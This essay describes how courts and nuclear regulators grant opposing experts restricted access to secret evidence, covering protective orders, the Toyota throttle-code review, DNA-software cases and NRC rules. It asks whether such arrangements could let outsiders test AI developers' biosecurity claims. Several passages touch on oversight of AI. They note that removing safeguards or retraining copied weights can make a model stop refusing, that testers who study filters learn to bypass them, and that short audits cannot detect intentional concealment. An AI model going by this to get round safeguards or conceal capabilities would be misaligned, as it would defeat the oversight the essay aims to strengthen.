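# How opposing experts get access to confidential and hazardous evidence, and whether it could work for AI

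## Why would a challenger need secret evidence, and what could go wrong?

Companies and government agencies often defend safety claims with evidence they do not publish. Nuclear plant operators do this with their guard plans, and AI developers with most records of how they tested a model. A person or group that disputes such a claim (the challenger) needs the evidence to show that the claim is wrong. The opposing expert is a technical specialist who works for the challenger. The company or agency that has the evidence (the evidence holder) has reasons to refuse access, some of them good. Courts, nuclear regulators and security agencies have handled such disputes for decades by letting a few selected people see the evidence under restrictions.

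Suppose an AI developer announces that its newest model gives no meaningful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. A public-health group doubts this and hires a virologist to test it. Real developers have changed their answers to this question. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it adopted stronger protections when it "could no longer confidently rule out" that its most advanced model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons. By August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company held that its models may significantly help relevant attackers but cannot "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. A dispute about "meaningful help" is therefore largely about how much help the model gives and how the developer measured it.

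### What the virologist would ask for

A challenger would start with the test questions, the model's answers and the marking scheme. Published safety reports mostly give scores instead. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the reports for three leading models from spring 2025 and found no example questions in any of them. The report for Claude Opus 4 covered a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, but readers could not tell whether the questions required recalling facts or planning.

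A test's format can also hide a difference in ability between models. OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on a version of a virology troubleshooting test in which the model picks one right answer. SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit behind the test, later ran both models on a harder version that requires every right answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The tie probably came from the easier format, on which both models may have hit a ceiling, but nobody could have known that from the equal scores alone.

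Next she would ask for logs, the stored records of users' questions, the model's answers, and its actions and reasoning in training, testing or use. A 2025 trial shows how much can depend on them. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks of laboratory tasks that mimic recovering a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and half also had leading AI models. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of the group with AI and 6.6% of the other group, and the difference was not statistically significant. Some readers took this as proof that the barrier was hands-on skill, which a chatbot could not supply.

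*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) uses participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models to re-examine a step that needs no bench skill, choosing the right DNA fragments from a list. In the original count, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had requested the right fragments, but only 12 built the correct DNA. Many of the 56 had requested several fragments, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones, so the original count made too many failures look like failures at the bench. According to the notebooks, 27 people used the wrong fragments in their last attempt, compared with 4 in the original count, and another four chose the wrong method of assembly. That leaves 29 people whose success could have depended on bench skill. Twelve of them succeeded, a rate of 41% rather than the 21% (12 of 56)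 implied by the original count.

This doesn't overturn the main result, and the 29 may have been the ablest participants, so 41% is best read as an upper figure. But it does change the explanation. The models had given bad advice at a step where AI ought to be useful, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. A developer that cited the trial today as reassurance about a new model would be relying on mistakes that older models made.

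From logs of ordinary use, the virologist would learn what people have actually tried. Anthropic (2026) publishes case studies of people who abused its models, but the company chooses which cases to include. Sometimes the most useful discovery is that a record is missing. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapon filters did not run on about 133 million exchanges from its human-feedback contractors. The setting that switched off the blocking also switched off the record of flagged traffic, so staff had to search the raw transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but Anthropic still revised its published February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low".

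Developers sometimes refuse to share evidence that a challenger requests. In August 2026 the US congressman Greg Casar asked Anthropic for the logs of three cybersecurity incidents involving its models, and the company did not release them. Anthropic assured him that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the behaviour. Casar (2026) replied that without the logs this was "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate".

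The third request is for the model without its safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous questions and add filters as a further barrier. If the public product refuses to answer the virologist's questions, she learns something about the safeguards but very little about what the model can do without them. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for safety reports (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), warns that tests run only with safeguards on can make a model look less dangerous than it will be once somebody finds a way around them. Anthropic removed the safeguards for one of its own trials, summarised by the Future of Life Institute (2025), in which participants in groups of 8 to 10 each had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without Claude's help. One or two strong participants can move the average in groups that small, so she would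 also want each person's plan and marks.

The last kind of evidence is the model's weights. These are the numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model turns a question into an answer. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor it, and can retrain it to stop refusing requests. With the weights, the virologist could look inside the model while it answers, or train it further on biology to find out what a determined user could get from it. Either might help her tell whether the model lacks an ability or has it but doesn't show it.

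Specialists sort these requests by depth of access. With black-box access, an expert can only send inputs and read outputs, but that is enough to detect some changes in a model's behavior. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports repeated runs of 542 biology prompts. In these runs, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57% in early November 2026, long after any launch report could have mentioned it. White-box access adds the model's internal values and weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also counts the ability to retrain the model as white-box access, and argues that deeper access reduces the number of dangerous abilities testers miss. An expert can do some of this work without a copy of the weights if the developer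 lets her use the tools through a controlled interface.

"Grey-box" access, the term for anything between black-box and white-box access, is best avoided in a request because a challenger who won it could get either of two things. Charnock and colleagues use the term for a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for logs, standing instructions and records of the model's actions, without any internals. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) points out that auditors also need data and computing power, and that more of these may permit an important audit even where a company withholds the model.

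### Three reasons to keep it secret

A developer might refuse the virologist because the material is commercially valuable, private or dangerous. In its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic cites commercial value and danger as its reasons for redacting text. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives the same two reasons and adds "preliminary analyses subject to ongoing refinement", which sounds more like reluctance to show unfinished work. The logs raise privacy concerns because users tell chatbots about their health, their families and their employers.

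Some material is harder to classify. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a test built from 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet published. Those results belong to other people, and the test stops working if later models train on the answers. It is closest to a commercial secret, because publishing it would destroy its value.

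The reasons for secrecy matter because they call for different remedies. If a rival company learns the developer's training methods through the virologist, the developer loses business. A court can roughly estimate the loss and order someone to pay damages. This only partly repairs the harm, because the rival still knows the methods and the person who leaked them may have no money. But the prospect of paying gives everyone who handles the material a reason to be careful.

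Compensation is much less useful when the material is dangerous. A biological attack could harm a great many people who had no part in the dispute, and no expert or campaign group could compensate them. Nobody can recall a working method once it has spread. Restrictions on hazardous evidence therefore have to prevent leaks, because punishing them afterwards comes too late. Privacy falls between the two cases. A payment can compensate a user but can't make the conversation private again, though the developer can often limit the exposure beforehand by removing names or showing the expert only a sample.

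A single log can raise all three concerns, and the evidence holder usually decides which labels to apply, so it can overuse them. The Next Web reports that Anthropic gave an instance of its own model access to internal documents and had it review the company's August 2026 risk report. In its review, the model criticised Anthropic for completely redacting an incident that the company could have described in general terms. Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair.

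### Whom the outsider works for

Four kinds of people might examine the developer's evidence. They may have identical training and read identical files, but they answer to different people.

| Role | Who appoints | Who pays | Who can dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing expert | The challenger | The challenger or its backers | The challenger; a tribunal can also bar an expert who breaks its rules |
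| Tribunal's expert | The court or hearing board | Usually the parties, in shares that the tribunal sets | The tribunal |
| Regulator's staff | The agency | The agency, from taxes or from fees on the industry | The agency, under its employment rules |
| Invited reviewer | The evidence holder | Often the evidence holder, sometimes a donor | The evidence holder, by ending the arrangement |

Only the opposing expert has the job of finding what is wrong with the claim. That job brings a temptation to exaggerate, but the other side's experts can expose exaggeration if they see the same material. An invited reviewer may be just as blunt. After Anthropic showed it non-public material, the non-profit evaluator METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the section did not adequately support its own conclusion. But Anthropic had invited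 METR. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of such assessments, and they want someone other than the audited company to fund the more demanding kinds of audit. Even an embedded evaluator, who works inside a developer with access close to that of its staff, is an invited reviewer. The public-health group's virologist has no invitation, so she needs either a right to see the evidence or someone with the power to order access.

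### Five controls and two tests

Every arrangement for showing her the evidence, from a court's protective order to a private contract, combines answers to the same five questions.

- Who is admitted? The developer might accept the virologist but object to a colleague who also advises a competitor.
- What do they see? She might get the test answers and a sample of logs, and no weights.
- Where do they see it? Brundage and colleagues suggest monitored laptops, rooms on the company's premises, or the "clean rooms" that companies use when they examine each other's books before a merger.
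- What may they take away? This could be her own notes, a set of statistics, or nothing.
- What may they say afterwards? She might publish freely, publish after the developer has removed passages, or report only to a judge.

Being stricter about one question can let a developer be looser about another. For example, it can show the virologist more inside the room if it lets her take nothing out. The fourth control is weaker than it looks, though, because people remember what they saw. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who reviews several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next, and that one who can retrain a model and study its filters learns how to get past them. If the virologist does get real help from the model, her own findings become hazardous evidence.

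An arrangement works if the expert can find real faults and the material stays secret. Meeting only one of these conditions is easy, since a developer could prevent leaks by showing the expert nothing, or let any critic look for faults by publishing its model's weights. Failures of both kinds are hard to spot. A leak may never be discovered, and an expert who reports no fault may only have lacked the access or the time to find one. Two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of a few weeks, in which the auditors take most of the company's statements at face value, cannot detect intentional concealment. If the virologist signed off on the developer's claim after an audit like that, the public-health group might be worse off than before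 it hired her, because the developer could now cite its opponent's own expert.

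## How does an attorneys'-eyes-only order work?

In a US civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, in a stage called discovery. A company can't refuse only because the documents are secret. If the public-health group had grounds to sue the AI developer, its lawyers could ask for the biology test results and the logs. The developer would probably then ask the court for a protective order, which would limit who may see the material and what they may do with it.

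Rule 26(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure gives judges the power to make attorneys'-eyes-only orders. The party that wants protection must first try to reach an agreement about it with its opponent, then show the judge "good cause". The judge can order that a trade secret "not be revealed or be revealed only in a specified way". An attorneys'-eyes-only order does the second, by revealing the secret to the opponent's outside lawyers and approved experts but not to the opponent itself.

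Lawyers usually adapt these orders from a template. A common one is the *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents, Highly Sensitive Confidential Information* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which covers San Francisco and Silicon Valley. In that court's patent cases, the template applies automatically until the judge enters a different order, so disputes over wording don't delay access to the evidence. The two sides usually agree on a text and the judge signs it. Each company then labels its own documents, and the labels take effect without a judge reviewing them first.

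### Three levels of secrecy

The least restrictive label in the template is "Confidential". The opponent's lawyers can show material with this label to their client's officers, directors and employees who need it for the case and have signed an undertaking.

The label "Highly Confidential – Attorneys' Eyes Only" is for extremely sensitive material whose disclosure to the opponent would create a substantial risk of serious harm that milder measures could not prevent. Outside lawyers and their staff can see it, along with approved experts, the court, and contractors such as stenographers. Anyone who wrote or originally received the document can also see it. The public-health group's director could not see it, even though the group brought the lawsuit.

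An optional third level, "Highly Confidential – Source Code", covers computer code and formulas, specifications and diagrams that describe software or hardware in detail. Nearly the same people may see this material, but with added physical restrictions on how they read it. The drafters had human-readable programs in mind, and a judge would have to decide whether an AI model's weights fit the definition.

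At every level, people who see the material may use it only for the lawsuit. The group's lawyers could not quote a secret test result in a press release or send it to a regulator, even one that might act on it sooner than the court.

### Getting the expert approved

The template defines an expert narrowly. She must have relevant specialist knowledge, and a party or its lawyers must have hired her for the case. She must not be a current or past employee of a party or of a party's competitor, however long ago she left, and she must not be expected to become one. Applied strictly to AI, where specialists often move between a handful of companies, this definition would rule out many of the people best able to examine a model. The parties can agree on a looser one. The same court's *Model Stipulated Protective Order* for standard litigation, which has only the "Confidential" level, has no such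 exclusion, and under it the lawyers don't have to name their expert to the other side before showing her the documents.

Before showing the virologist attorneys'-eyes-only material, her lawyers would write to the developer with her name, her city, her résumé, her current employer and the general kinds of material they want to show her. They would also list everyone who had paid her, funded her work or used her professional services in her field over the past five years, and every case in which she had testified in that time. The developer would then have 14 days to object in writing, with detailed reasons. If it didn't object in time, she could see the material.

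After an objection, the two sides have seven days to try to agree, and they must talk to each other rather than just exchange letters. If they fail, her side has to file a motion asking the judge for permission, explaining why she needs the material, assessing the risk and suggesting further safeguards. But the developer has to prove that the risk of harm outweighs the need. This burden of proof favours access in doubtful cases, although her side still has to pay for the motion and wait for the ruling.

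The developer learns from the disclosure who is helping its opponent and who funds them, so a scientist whose laboratory hopes for a grant from the developer might turn the job down. In a footnote, the Northern District of California offers an alternative that lets the expert stay anonymous, as long as she is not an officer, director or employee of a competitor and does not expect to become one.

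Once approved, she signs a declaration under penalty of perjury that she has read the order and will obey it. She also agrees to remain under the court's authority after the case ends. If she breaks the order, the judge can hold her in contempt and fine or jail her.

### Inside the source-code room

The expert must travel to see material at the third level. Under the template, the company sets up a secured computer in a secured room, usually at its lawyers' office. The computer has no connection to the internet or any other machine. The company must provide the code in a form she can search. She works during business hours and may not copy any of the code onto any device. The company's staff may watch her, but only to make sure she isn't recording or copying.

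She can ask for paper copies of limited portions of the code that she needs for her report, a court filing or the questioning of a witness, but not just because she would rather read on paper. The company prints, numbers and labels the pages. If it thinks she has asked for too much, her side has to justify the request, which reverses the usual burden. She must keep the pages in a locked area and may not scan or photograph them. Her side also keeps a record of everyone who has inspected any of the code, on screen or on paper.

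The template leaves some practical matters open, including phones and notes. *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc.*, a summary by the law firm K&L Gates, describes how a judge settled several of them in a 2013 patent case in the same court. The court required EPL's reviewers to work and take notes on an encrypted computer that Apple supplied. Such notes are sensitive for a reviewer as well, since they would show Apple's lawyers which parts of the code interested her. The court banned phones and other recording devices, and Apple promised to provide a landline. The judge kept the template's printing rule and refused to let EPL make electronic copies. If either side needed to submit code to the court electronically, the two sides would have to discuss how.

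When a case ends, the template gives each side 60 days to return or destroy the other's secrets and certify that it has done so. Lawyers may still keep an archive of court papers, expert reports and the experts' own work, even if these contain secret material. In *EPL*, the court approved a stricter term requiring EPL to return or destroy any document containing source code. Either way, the duty of secrecy continues after the case until the company or a judge lifts it.

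These rooms were first used in disputes over conventional software, but copyright plaintiffs have since used similar rooms to inspect AI companies' training data.

### Why the client's own lawyers may have to stay out

When a company sues a rival, its staff lawyers often want to see the rival's documents. In *U.S. Steel v. United States* (1984), a dispute over steel imports, a trade court had denied such lawyers access. The appeals court for the Federal Circuit held that a lawyer could not be disqualified just for being an employee. The judge should ask whether the lawyer takes part in "competitive decision-making", which means helping the employer decide things such as prices or product design using similar information about a competitor.

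*Brown Bag Software v. Symantec* (1992) reached the opposite result because its facts were different. Brown Bag's in-house lawyer advised the company on a wide range of business matters, including contracts and marketing. The appeals court that covers California upheld an order that kept him from seeing Symantec's trade secrets, though Brown Bag could still have an independent consultant examine them. The judges reasoned that reading the secrets would force him to choose between giving his employer worse advice and risking the use of what he knew, even though they did not doubt his honesty. The template follows the same reasoning. An optional clause lets named in-house lawyers see protected material if they have no part in competitive decisions, but they still cannot see source code.

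The test works less well for a challenger that is not a business rival. A public-health charity sets no prices and designs no products, so its staff lawyer would probably pass. But his lack of a role in pricing has no bearing on whether he can be trusted with a method for making a virus more dangerous.

Someone who has read a rival's unreleased designs could also use them later in a patent application, perhaps without realising where the idea came from. The template therefore has an optional "prosecution bar", which stops anyone who has seen the top-level material, experts included, from drafting patent claims on a specified subject or arguing for them at the patent office. The bar lasts until two years after the case ends. In *In re Deutsche Bank* (2010), the Federal Circuit required a company that wants such a bar to show that the bar's length, its subject and the information that triggers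 it reasonably match the risk. Plans for new technology would normally justify a bar, but financial records would not. A lawyer can also ask for an exemption based on the work he actually does.

An AI developer might want an equivalent bar on consulting for other AI companies. The template already allows for limits on an expert's other work during the case, and the reasoning in *Deutsche Bank* would be a sensible guide to how strict they should be. A specialist who earns a living from consulting could lose more in fees from a two-year bar than the case pays.

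### Challenging a label

A company that marks everything secret makes its opponent's work slower and more expensive. The Northern District of California's template order prohibits "mass, indiscriminate, or routinized" labelling, and a company risks sanctions if its labels are clearly unjustified or applied for an improper purpose.

Either side, or an outsider such as a newspaper, can challenge a label at any time. The challenger writes to the company, identifying each label and explaining the objection, and the two must begin talks within 14 days. If the talks fail, the company must ask the judge to keep the label and persuade the judge that the material deserves protection. It normally has to file this request within 21 days of the original letter, and the label lapses if it misses the deadline. The material stays secret until the judge rules. A party that makes frivolous challenges can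 be sanctioned.

In principle this favours openness, but the lawyers have little reason to challenge a label. They and their expert can already read the document and rely on it in the case. Removing the label mostly benefits their client and the public, and it costs money that the lawyers could spend on winning. When a case has thousands of labelled documents, I expect most labels to stay in place because nobody objects.

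A party that wants to file the material in court under seal (hidden from the public) needs more than the label. It has to show the judge that this particular material qualifies, for instance as a trade secret. If the judge refuses, the other side can normally file it publicly.

The template also has a procedure for leaks. Anyone who discovers that secret material has reached the wrong person must tell the company immediately, try to get every copy back, and ask the recipient to sign the undertaking.

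### What Michael Barr found in Toyota's code

*Bookout v. Toyota*, an Oklahoma state court case, is an unusually well-documented example of what an opposing expert can find under such terms. In September 2007 Jean Bookout was leaving a highway in her 2005 Toyota Camry, with her friend Barbara Schwarz as passenger, when the car failed to slow down. According to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a vehicle-safety firm critical of Toyota, Bookout pulled the parking brake and one rear tyre left a 150-foot skid mark, but the car ran down the ramp, crossed the road at the bottom and hit an embankment. Schwarz died of her injuries, and Bookout took five months to recover.

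Toyota's lawyers suggested that Bookout had pumped the accelerator by mistake and reached the brake too late, according to slides by Koopman (2014), a computer engineer who testified against the company. Her lawyers blamed the software that controlled the throttle, which regulates the engine's power. This was a hard case to make because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, had already investigated similar complaints and brought in NASA engineers to examine Toyota's electronics. Middleboro Review's *Embedded Expert* (2013) quotes the transportation secretary announcing the result in February 2011: "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas."

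Lawyers for many of the people suing Toyota hired Michael Barr, a specialist in embedded software, which runs inside machines. In *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration*, Barr (2013) says he led a team of seven engineers from January 2012, in a secure room near his home in Maryland. Guards made sure that nobody carried paper in or out, and the reviewers could not wear belts or watches. In his slides for the jury, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, Barr put the team's time with the code at about 18 months, while Safety Research & Strategies puts it at more than 20. Both are much longer than the few weeks that an AI evaluator typically gets.

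*Case Protective Order* (2011), from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, sets out the rules for a room of this kind. It governed access to Toyota's code in the federal lawsuits running alongside the Oklahoma case. The published copy has long passages blacked out, including the limit on how many people could enter. A neutral administrator, independent of both sides and of the guards' employer, ran the computers. Toyota got ten days' notice of each new visitor's name. The experts could bring their own analysis software if they disclosed it five business days ahead, and they had to give Toyota a copy of any tool that was not on sale. They took notes in bound books with numbered pages, and Toyota had no right to read their work. The order also gave them the passages the government had removed from NASA's public report, so they could start from what NASA had learned.

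Barr concluded that the Camry's throttle software was defective. The software consisted of 24 programs, called tasks, that were all supposed to keep running. One of them, which the trial documents call Task X because its real name is secret, calculated how far to open the throttle. It also ran the cruise control and many of the fail-safes. For each task, the operating system stored a single bit, a one or a zero, to record whether the task was active. If a fault flipped Task X's bit, the task would stop. The throttle could then stay where it was no matter how the driver moved the accelerator, and the fail-safes in Task X would stop too.

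Toyota's engineers had stored many important values twice so that a mismatch would reveal corrupted memory. Barr found that they had not done this for the bits that kept tasks running or for the throttle's target angle. A separate "watchdog" was supposed to restart the system when something went wrong, but most tasks could stop running without it detecting the problem. In one vehicle test on Barr's slides, a Camry with a set speed of 68 mph went past 90 after a task stopped running, and no fail-safe activated for about 30 seconds.

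These tests were good evidence that the fail-safes had gaps. They could not establish how often a task dies on the road.

The comparison with NASA is more relevant to access. NASA was also a competent outside reviewer, but it worked for the regulator, had less time and did not receive all the code. The figures below come from Barr and from Safety Research & Strategies.

| | NASA's review | Barr's review |
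|---|---|---|
| Code for the monitor chip, which checks the main processor | Not provided | Reviewed |
| Peak use of the stack, a small area of working memory | 41%, the figure Toyota supplied | 94%, from the team's own analysis |
| Hardware that corrects flipped bits in the main processor's memory | Believed present, on Toyota's word | Absent |
| Violations of an industry coding standard | 7,134, from 35 rules and part of the code | 81,514, from the standard's 2004 edition |

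The two middle rows are more telling than the last, where the large difference mostly reflects that Barr applied more rules to more code. If the stack overflows, it can overwrite neighbouring data, including the bits that keep tasks running. NASA was worried about this but, relying on Toyota's figure, thought the stack had plenty of room. Barr found that Toyota's calculation had left out about 350 functions and the operating system's use of the stack. NASA also believed that the hardware would catch flipped bits, because Toyota had told it so in an email. Barr's team had the code and enough time to check such statements itself.

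NASA had reported that it could not find a software cause, but it had not ruled one out. The transportation secretary's summary was more confident than NASA's report.

### The verdict, and whether Barr was right

On October 24, 2013 (Dunn, 2013, *Toyota's killer firmware*), the jury found against Toyota and awarded $1.5 million to each of the two victims' sides. It also found that the company had acted with "reckless disregard", which allowed for punitive damages. Toyota settled for an undisclosed sum within hours, before the jury could set those damages.

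The verdict did not rest on the code review alone. Bookout's lawyer said that it rested partly on the skid marks, which showed that she had been braking and which Toyota could not explain. Barr told the jury that he could not identify with complete certainty which defect had caused the crash, because restarting the car erases the evidence. He concluded, partly by elimination, that the death of Task X was more likely than not the cause. The inspections had found no mechanical fault, nothing indicated that a floor mat had trapped the pedal, and a witness had described an alert driver using the brakes.

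An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016), an engineering journal, calls this theory "not credible". The argument involves a fail-safe on the monitor chip. If Task X died and the driver then pressed or released the brake, the chip should have detected the inconsistency within about a fifth of a second and cut the throttle to idle. Barr answered that this did not work if the driver already had her foot on the brake when the task died. The fail-safe would then act only after she lifted her foot completely, and many people who pump their brakes never do. His account therefore requires that Bookout was braking when the task died and never fully released the pedal. That is possible for someone slowing down on an exit ramp, but it is a much more specific claim than that the software was defective.

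The critic had not seen Toyota's code and worked from the public trial materials. He also disclosed that several carmakers had hired his company after his review. Neither fact makes him wrong about the brake, because that argument depends on how the fail-safe was designed to behave, which Barr had described in open court.

The regulator, NHTSA, was not persuaded either. In 2015 it refused to investigate sudden surges in Toyota Corollas, although the NHTSA notice shows that the petitioner had cited Barr's findings. The agency called his theories unproven, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *NHTSA Denies Toyota Unintended Acceleration Defect Petition*. It had a fair point about relevance, because the Corolla's computer was made by a different company and ran different software, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *U.S. won't probe Toyota acceleration*. NHTSA added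 in a letter that earlier studies had traced low-speed surges mostly to drivers pressing the wrong pedal, and that the National Academy of Sciences had found the agency's reasoning justified.

I think Barr's review succeeded as a test of Toyota's safety claims but was less conclusive about this crash. It exposed weak fail-safes and showed that an official investigation had made false assumptions. Someone challenging an AI developer would usually need only to test the developer's safety claims.

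### DNA software in two criminal cases

Judges also use protective orders in criminal cases, which have their own disclosure rules. New York City's medical examiner had developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), a program that estimated how strongly a mixed DNA sample pointed to a suspect. In 2016, in *United States v. Johnson*, federal judge Valerie Caproni ordered the medical examiner's laboratory to give the program's source code to the defence under a protective order. The defence's expert, Nathaniel Adams, found that the program dropped some of the DNA data from its calculation in some circumstances, which the laboratory had not disclosed. The laboratory defended the tool's accuracy.

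By then it had used FST in well over a thousand cases. Adams's findings were relevant to other defendants, but the protective order stopped him from sharing them. The news organisation ProPublica asked Caproni to lift the order. She did so in October 2017, and ProPublica then published the code.

*State v. Pickett* (2021) concerned TrueAllele, a commercial program for the same kind of analysis. New Jersey prosecutors used it against Corey Pickett, who was charged with murder, and the trial judge refused his experts independent access to the code. The program's maker, Cybergenetics, offered an inspection under terms that included a $1 million liability for mishandling the material. It also argued that a review would be impractical, because reading all 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years. The appeals court ordered disclosure so that Pickett's experts could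 examine whether TrueAllele was accurate, which the court did not need to decide itself. It accepted that secrecy was a real concern, but said "the solution is producing it under a protective order".

Challengers in these cases can afford less than those in Toyota's, where lawyers with hundreds of potential claims backed Barr's team. A defendant who depends on public funds may win access to the code but be unable to pay an expert to spend months reading it, and a $1 million penalty would deter most individual experts.

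### What the secrecy costs

An expert under a protective order can discuss the evidence only with other people whom the order admits, so he cannot test a surprising result by showing it to outside colleagues, as scientists normally do. Barr had six engineers to argue with, but he could not send the code for the brake fail-safe to an outside specialist and ask whether he had missed something. His critic in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine was free to publish but could not look at the code. The people who could have settled their disagreement were the experts in the lawsuit, each of whom was paid by one of the two sides.

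The client has even less information. The public-health group would have to decide whether to continue, settle or drop the case without being able to read the evidence. Nobody at the group could tell if the virologist had exaggerated or missed the most important log. The developer's experts would attack any of her mistakes that hurt the developer, but they would have no reason to mention a fault she had overlooked. Barr's slides list ten of his chapters that, he said, Toyota's software expert had not rebutted. A client could take some reassurance from that, though an expert may leave a point unanswered for tactical reasons.

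The public often learns nothing about what the experts found. Barr wrote a report of more than 800 pages and said he didn't think anyone could find it outside the court system. The Central District of California's order barred anyone who had reviewed the code from using what they learned in any other dispute or proceeding, so an expert who discovered a danger to other drivers could not take the secret details to the regulator. Toyota also reserved the right to ask the judge to halt the review and seal off the room if the other side's experts or lawyers deliberately made their opinions of the code public. A federal court kept an expert's report on flaws in Georgia's voting machines sealed for about two years.

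Access also came late. In August 2013 Toyota asked a federal judge to strike Barr's report in a separate case, arguing that it introduced a new theory of the defect (Bronstad, 2013, *Toyota Attacks Alleged Evidence of Accelerator Software Bug*). The plaintiffs replied that he was only supplementing earlier testimony. An expert who needs more than a year to understand the material will still be learning things after the deadlines have passed.

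The public learned most of what it knows about Toyota's software from the Oklahoma trial, where Barr testified in open court. According to Barr, no other jury had heard evidence about the software defects. Earlier cases had ended before his team got access, relied on other theories or settled, and about 500 injury claims were still pending. A company that fears an expert's findings can offer to settle before she testifies, and an individual plaintiff with medical bills has good reason to accept. A public-health group that sued to warn people would have to turn the money down and go to trial.

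## How do nuclear regulators share security information with opponents?

Protective orders in civil lawsuits mostly cover trade secrets. A nuclear plant's security plan is hazardous evidence because it could help attackers. US nuclear regulators let some opponents of a plant read parts of these plans, and have argued with them over the terms since the 1970s. The virologist would be asking an AI developer for similar access.

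The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian nuclear plants in the United States. Before it grants or changes a licence, people whose interests the decision could affect may ask for a hearing. An intervenor is a person or group that joins the hearing as a party, often to oppose the licence. To be admitted, it must file at least one admissible contention, which is a specific objection that is supported by facts or expert opinion and would change the outcome if proved. Three judges from the agency's Atomic Safety and Licensing Board hear the case, and appeals go to the commissioners who head the agency. The agency's staff, who review the application, also take part as a party, often on the applicant's side.

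A group that suspects a flaw in a secret guard plan therefore needs a specific objection to get into the hearing, but it may need to see the plan to write one.

### What the law protects

Section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress added in 1980, requires the NRC to forbid unauthorised disclosure of detailed security measures for nuclear plants and materials if disclosure could significantly raise the risk of theft or sabotage. The agency calls this material Safeguards Information (SGI) and must restrict it no more than is needed to protect the public. SGI is unclassified, but people who disclose it without permission can face fines and prosecution. At the Catawba plant in South Carolina, SGI included maps showing every security camera and the guards' instructions for responding to an attack.

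The NRC also withholds less dangerous material, such as a reactor designer's trade secrets, as sensitive unclassified non-safeguards information (SUNSI).

An outsider who wants to read Safeguards Information (SGI) must pass two tests. To establish that she is trustworthy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) looks into her background and the FBI checks her fingerprints against criminal records. She must also have a need to know, which is judged for a particular document and task, so someone with a high security clearance can still fail this test.

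The hearing rules are in Part 2 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR), and the rules for protecting SGI are in Part 73. Under section 73.2, a person who wants SGI for a hearing must show that she needs it to propose or argue a specific contention. She must also have the knowledge, skill, training or education to use it, though a group or its lawyer can rely on a qualified expert for this. If the NRC's staff have a copy of the document, they make the first decision on her request. Otherwise, whoever created the document makes it. The judges settle any disputes.

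### From the hearing notice to the objection

When an application contains protected material, the NRC attaches an access order to the notice that invites hearing requests. One such order, in the Federal Register (2010), covered the University of Maryland's application to run a small training reactor for another 20 years. Anyone who wanted to see the protected material had 10 days to write to the NRC. The letter had to explain how the licence could harm the person or group and why they needed the information for a specific contention. It also had to name everyone who would read the safeguards information (SGI), including assistants. The NRC warned that broad requests would probably fail and that its staff might black out parts of a document before releasing it.

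Each person seeking access had to complete a background questionnaire, supply fingerprints and pay $200. NRC staff then had 10 days to decide whether the group probably had standing (a sufficient stake in the outcome) and whether it needed the information. The background check began only if they decided yes on both, and the NRC allowed about six months for it. Before finding someone untrustworthy, the agency had to show her the records it had considered and let her correct or explain them. She could appeal a refusal, and a company could appeal a decision to grant her access if disclosure would harm its interests.

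An approved reader had to sign a non-disclosure affidavit before seeing the documents. She could keep them at her own office if it met the NRC's storage rules, or read them at a site that already did. She then had 25 days to file contentions based on them. All other contentions were due by day 60, so a group had to file those months before it knew whether it would have any based on the documents.

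The NRC still follows most of these steps for SUNSI. Its February 2026 notice, *Duke Energy Carolinas, LLC; Belews Creek; Belews Creek Early Site Permit Application*, concerns a site in North Carolina that Duke wants approved before it chooses a reactor design. The application contains no SGI, so the process is quicker.

| | SGI, University of Maryland, 2010 | SUNSI, Belews Creek, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
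| Deadline for requesting access | Day 10 | Day 10 |
| What the group must show | Probable standing, need to know for a specific contention, and technical competence | Probable standing, a legitimate need, and why the public versions are not enough |
| Check on each reader | Questionnaire, fingerprints and a $200 fee | None, though readers may have to sign a non-disclosure agreement |
| Staff decision on need | Day 20 | Day 20 |
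| Staff target for finishing checks and redactions and asking for a protective order | Day 190 | Day 40 |
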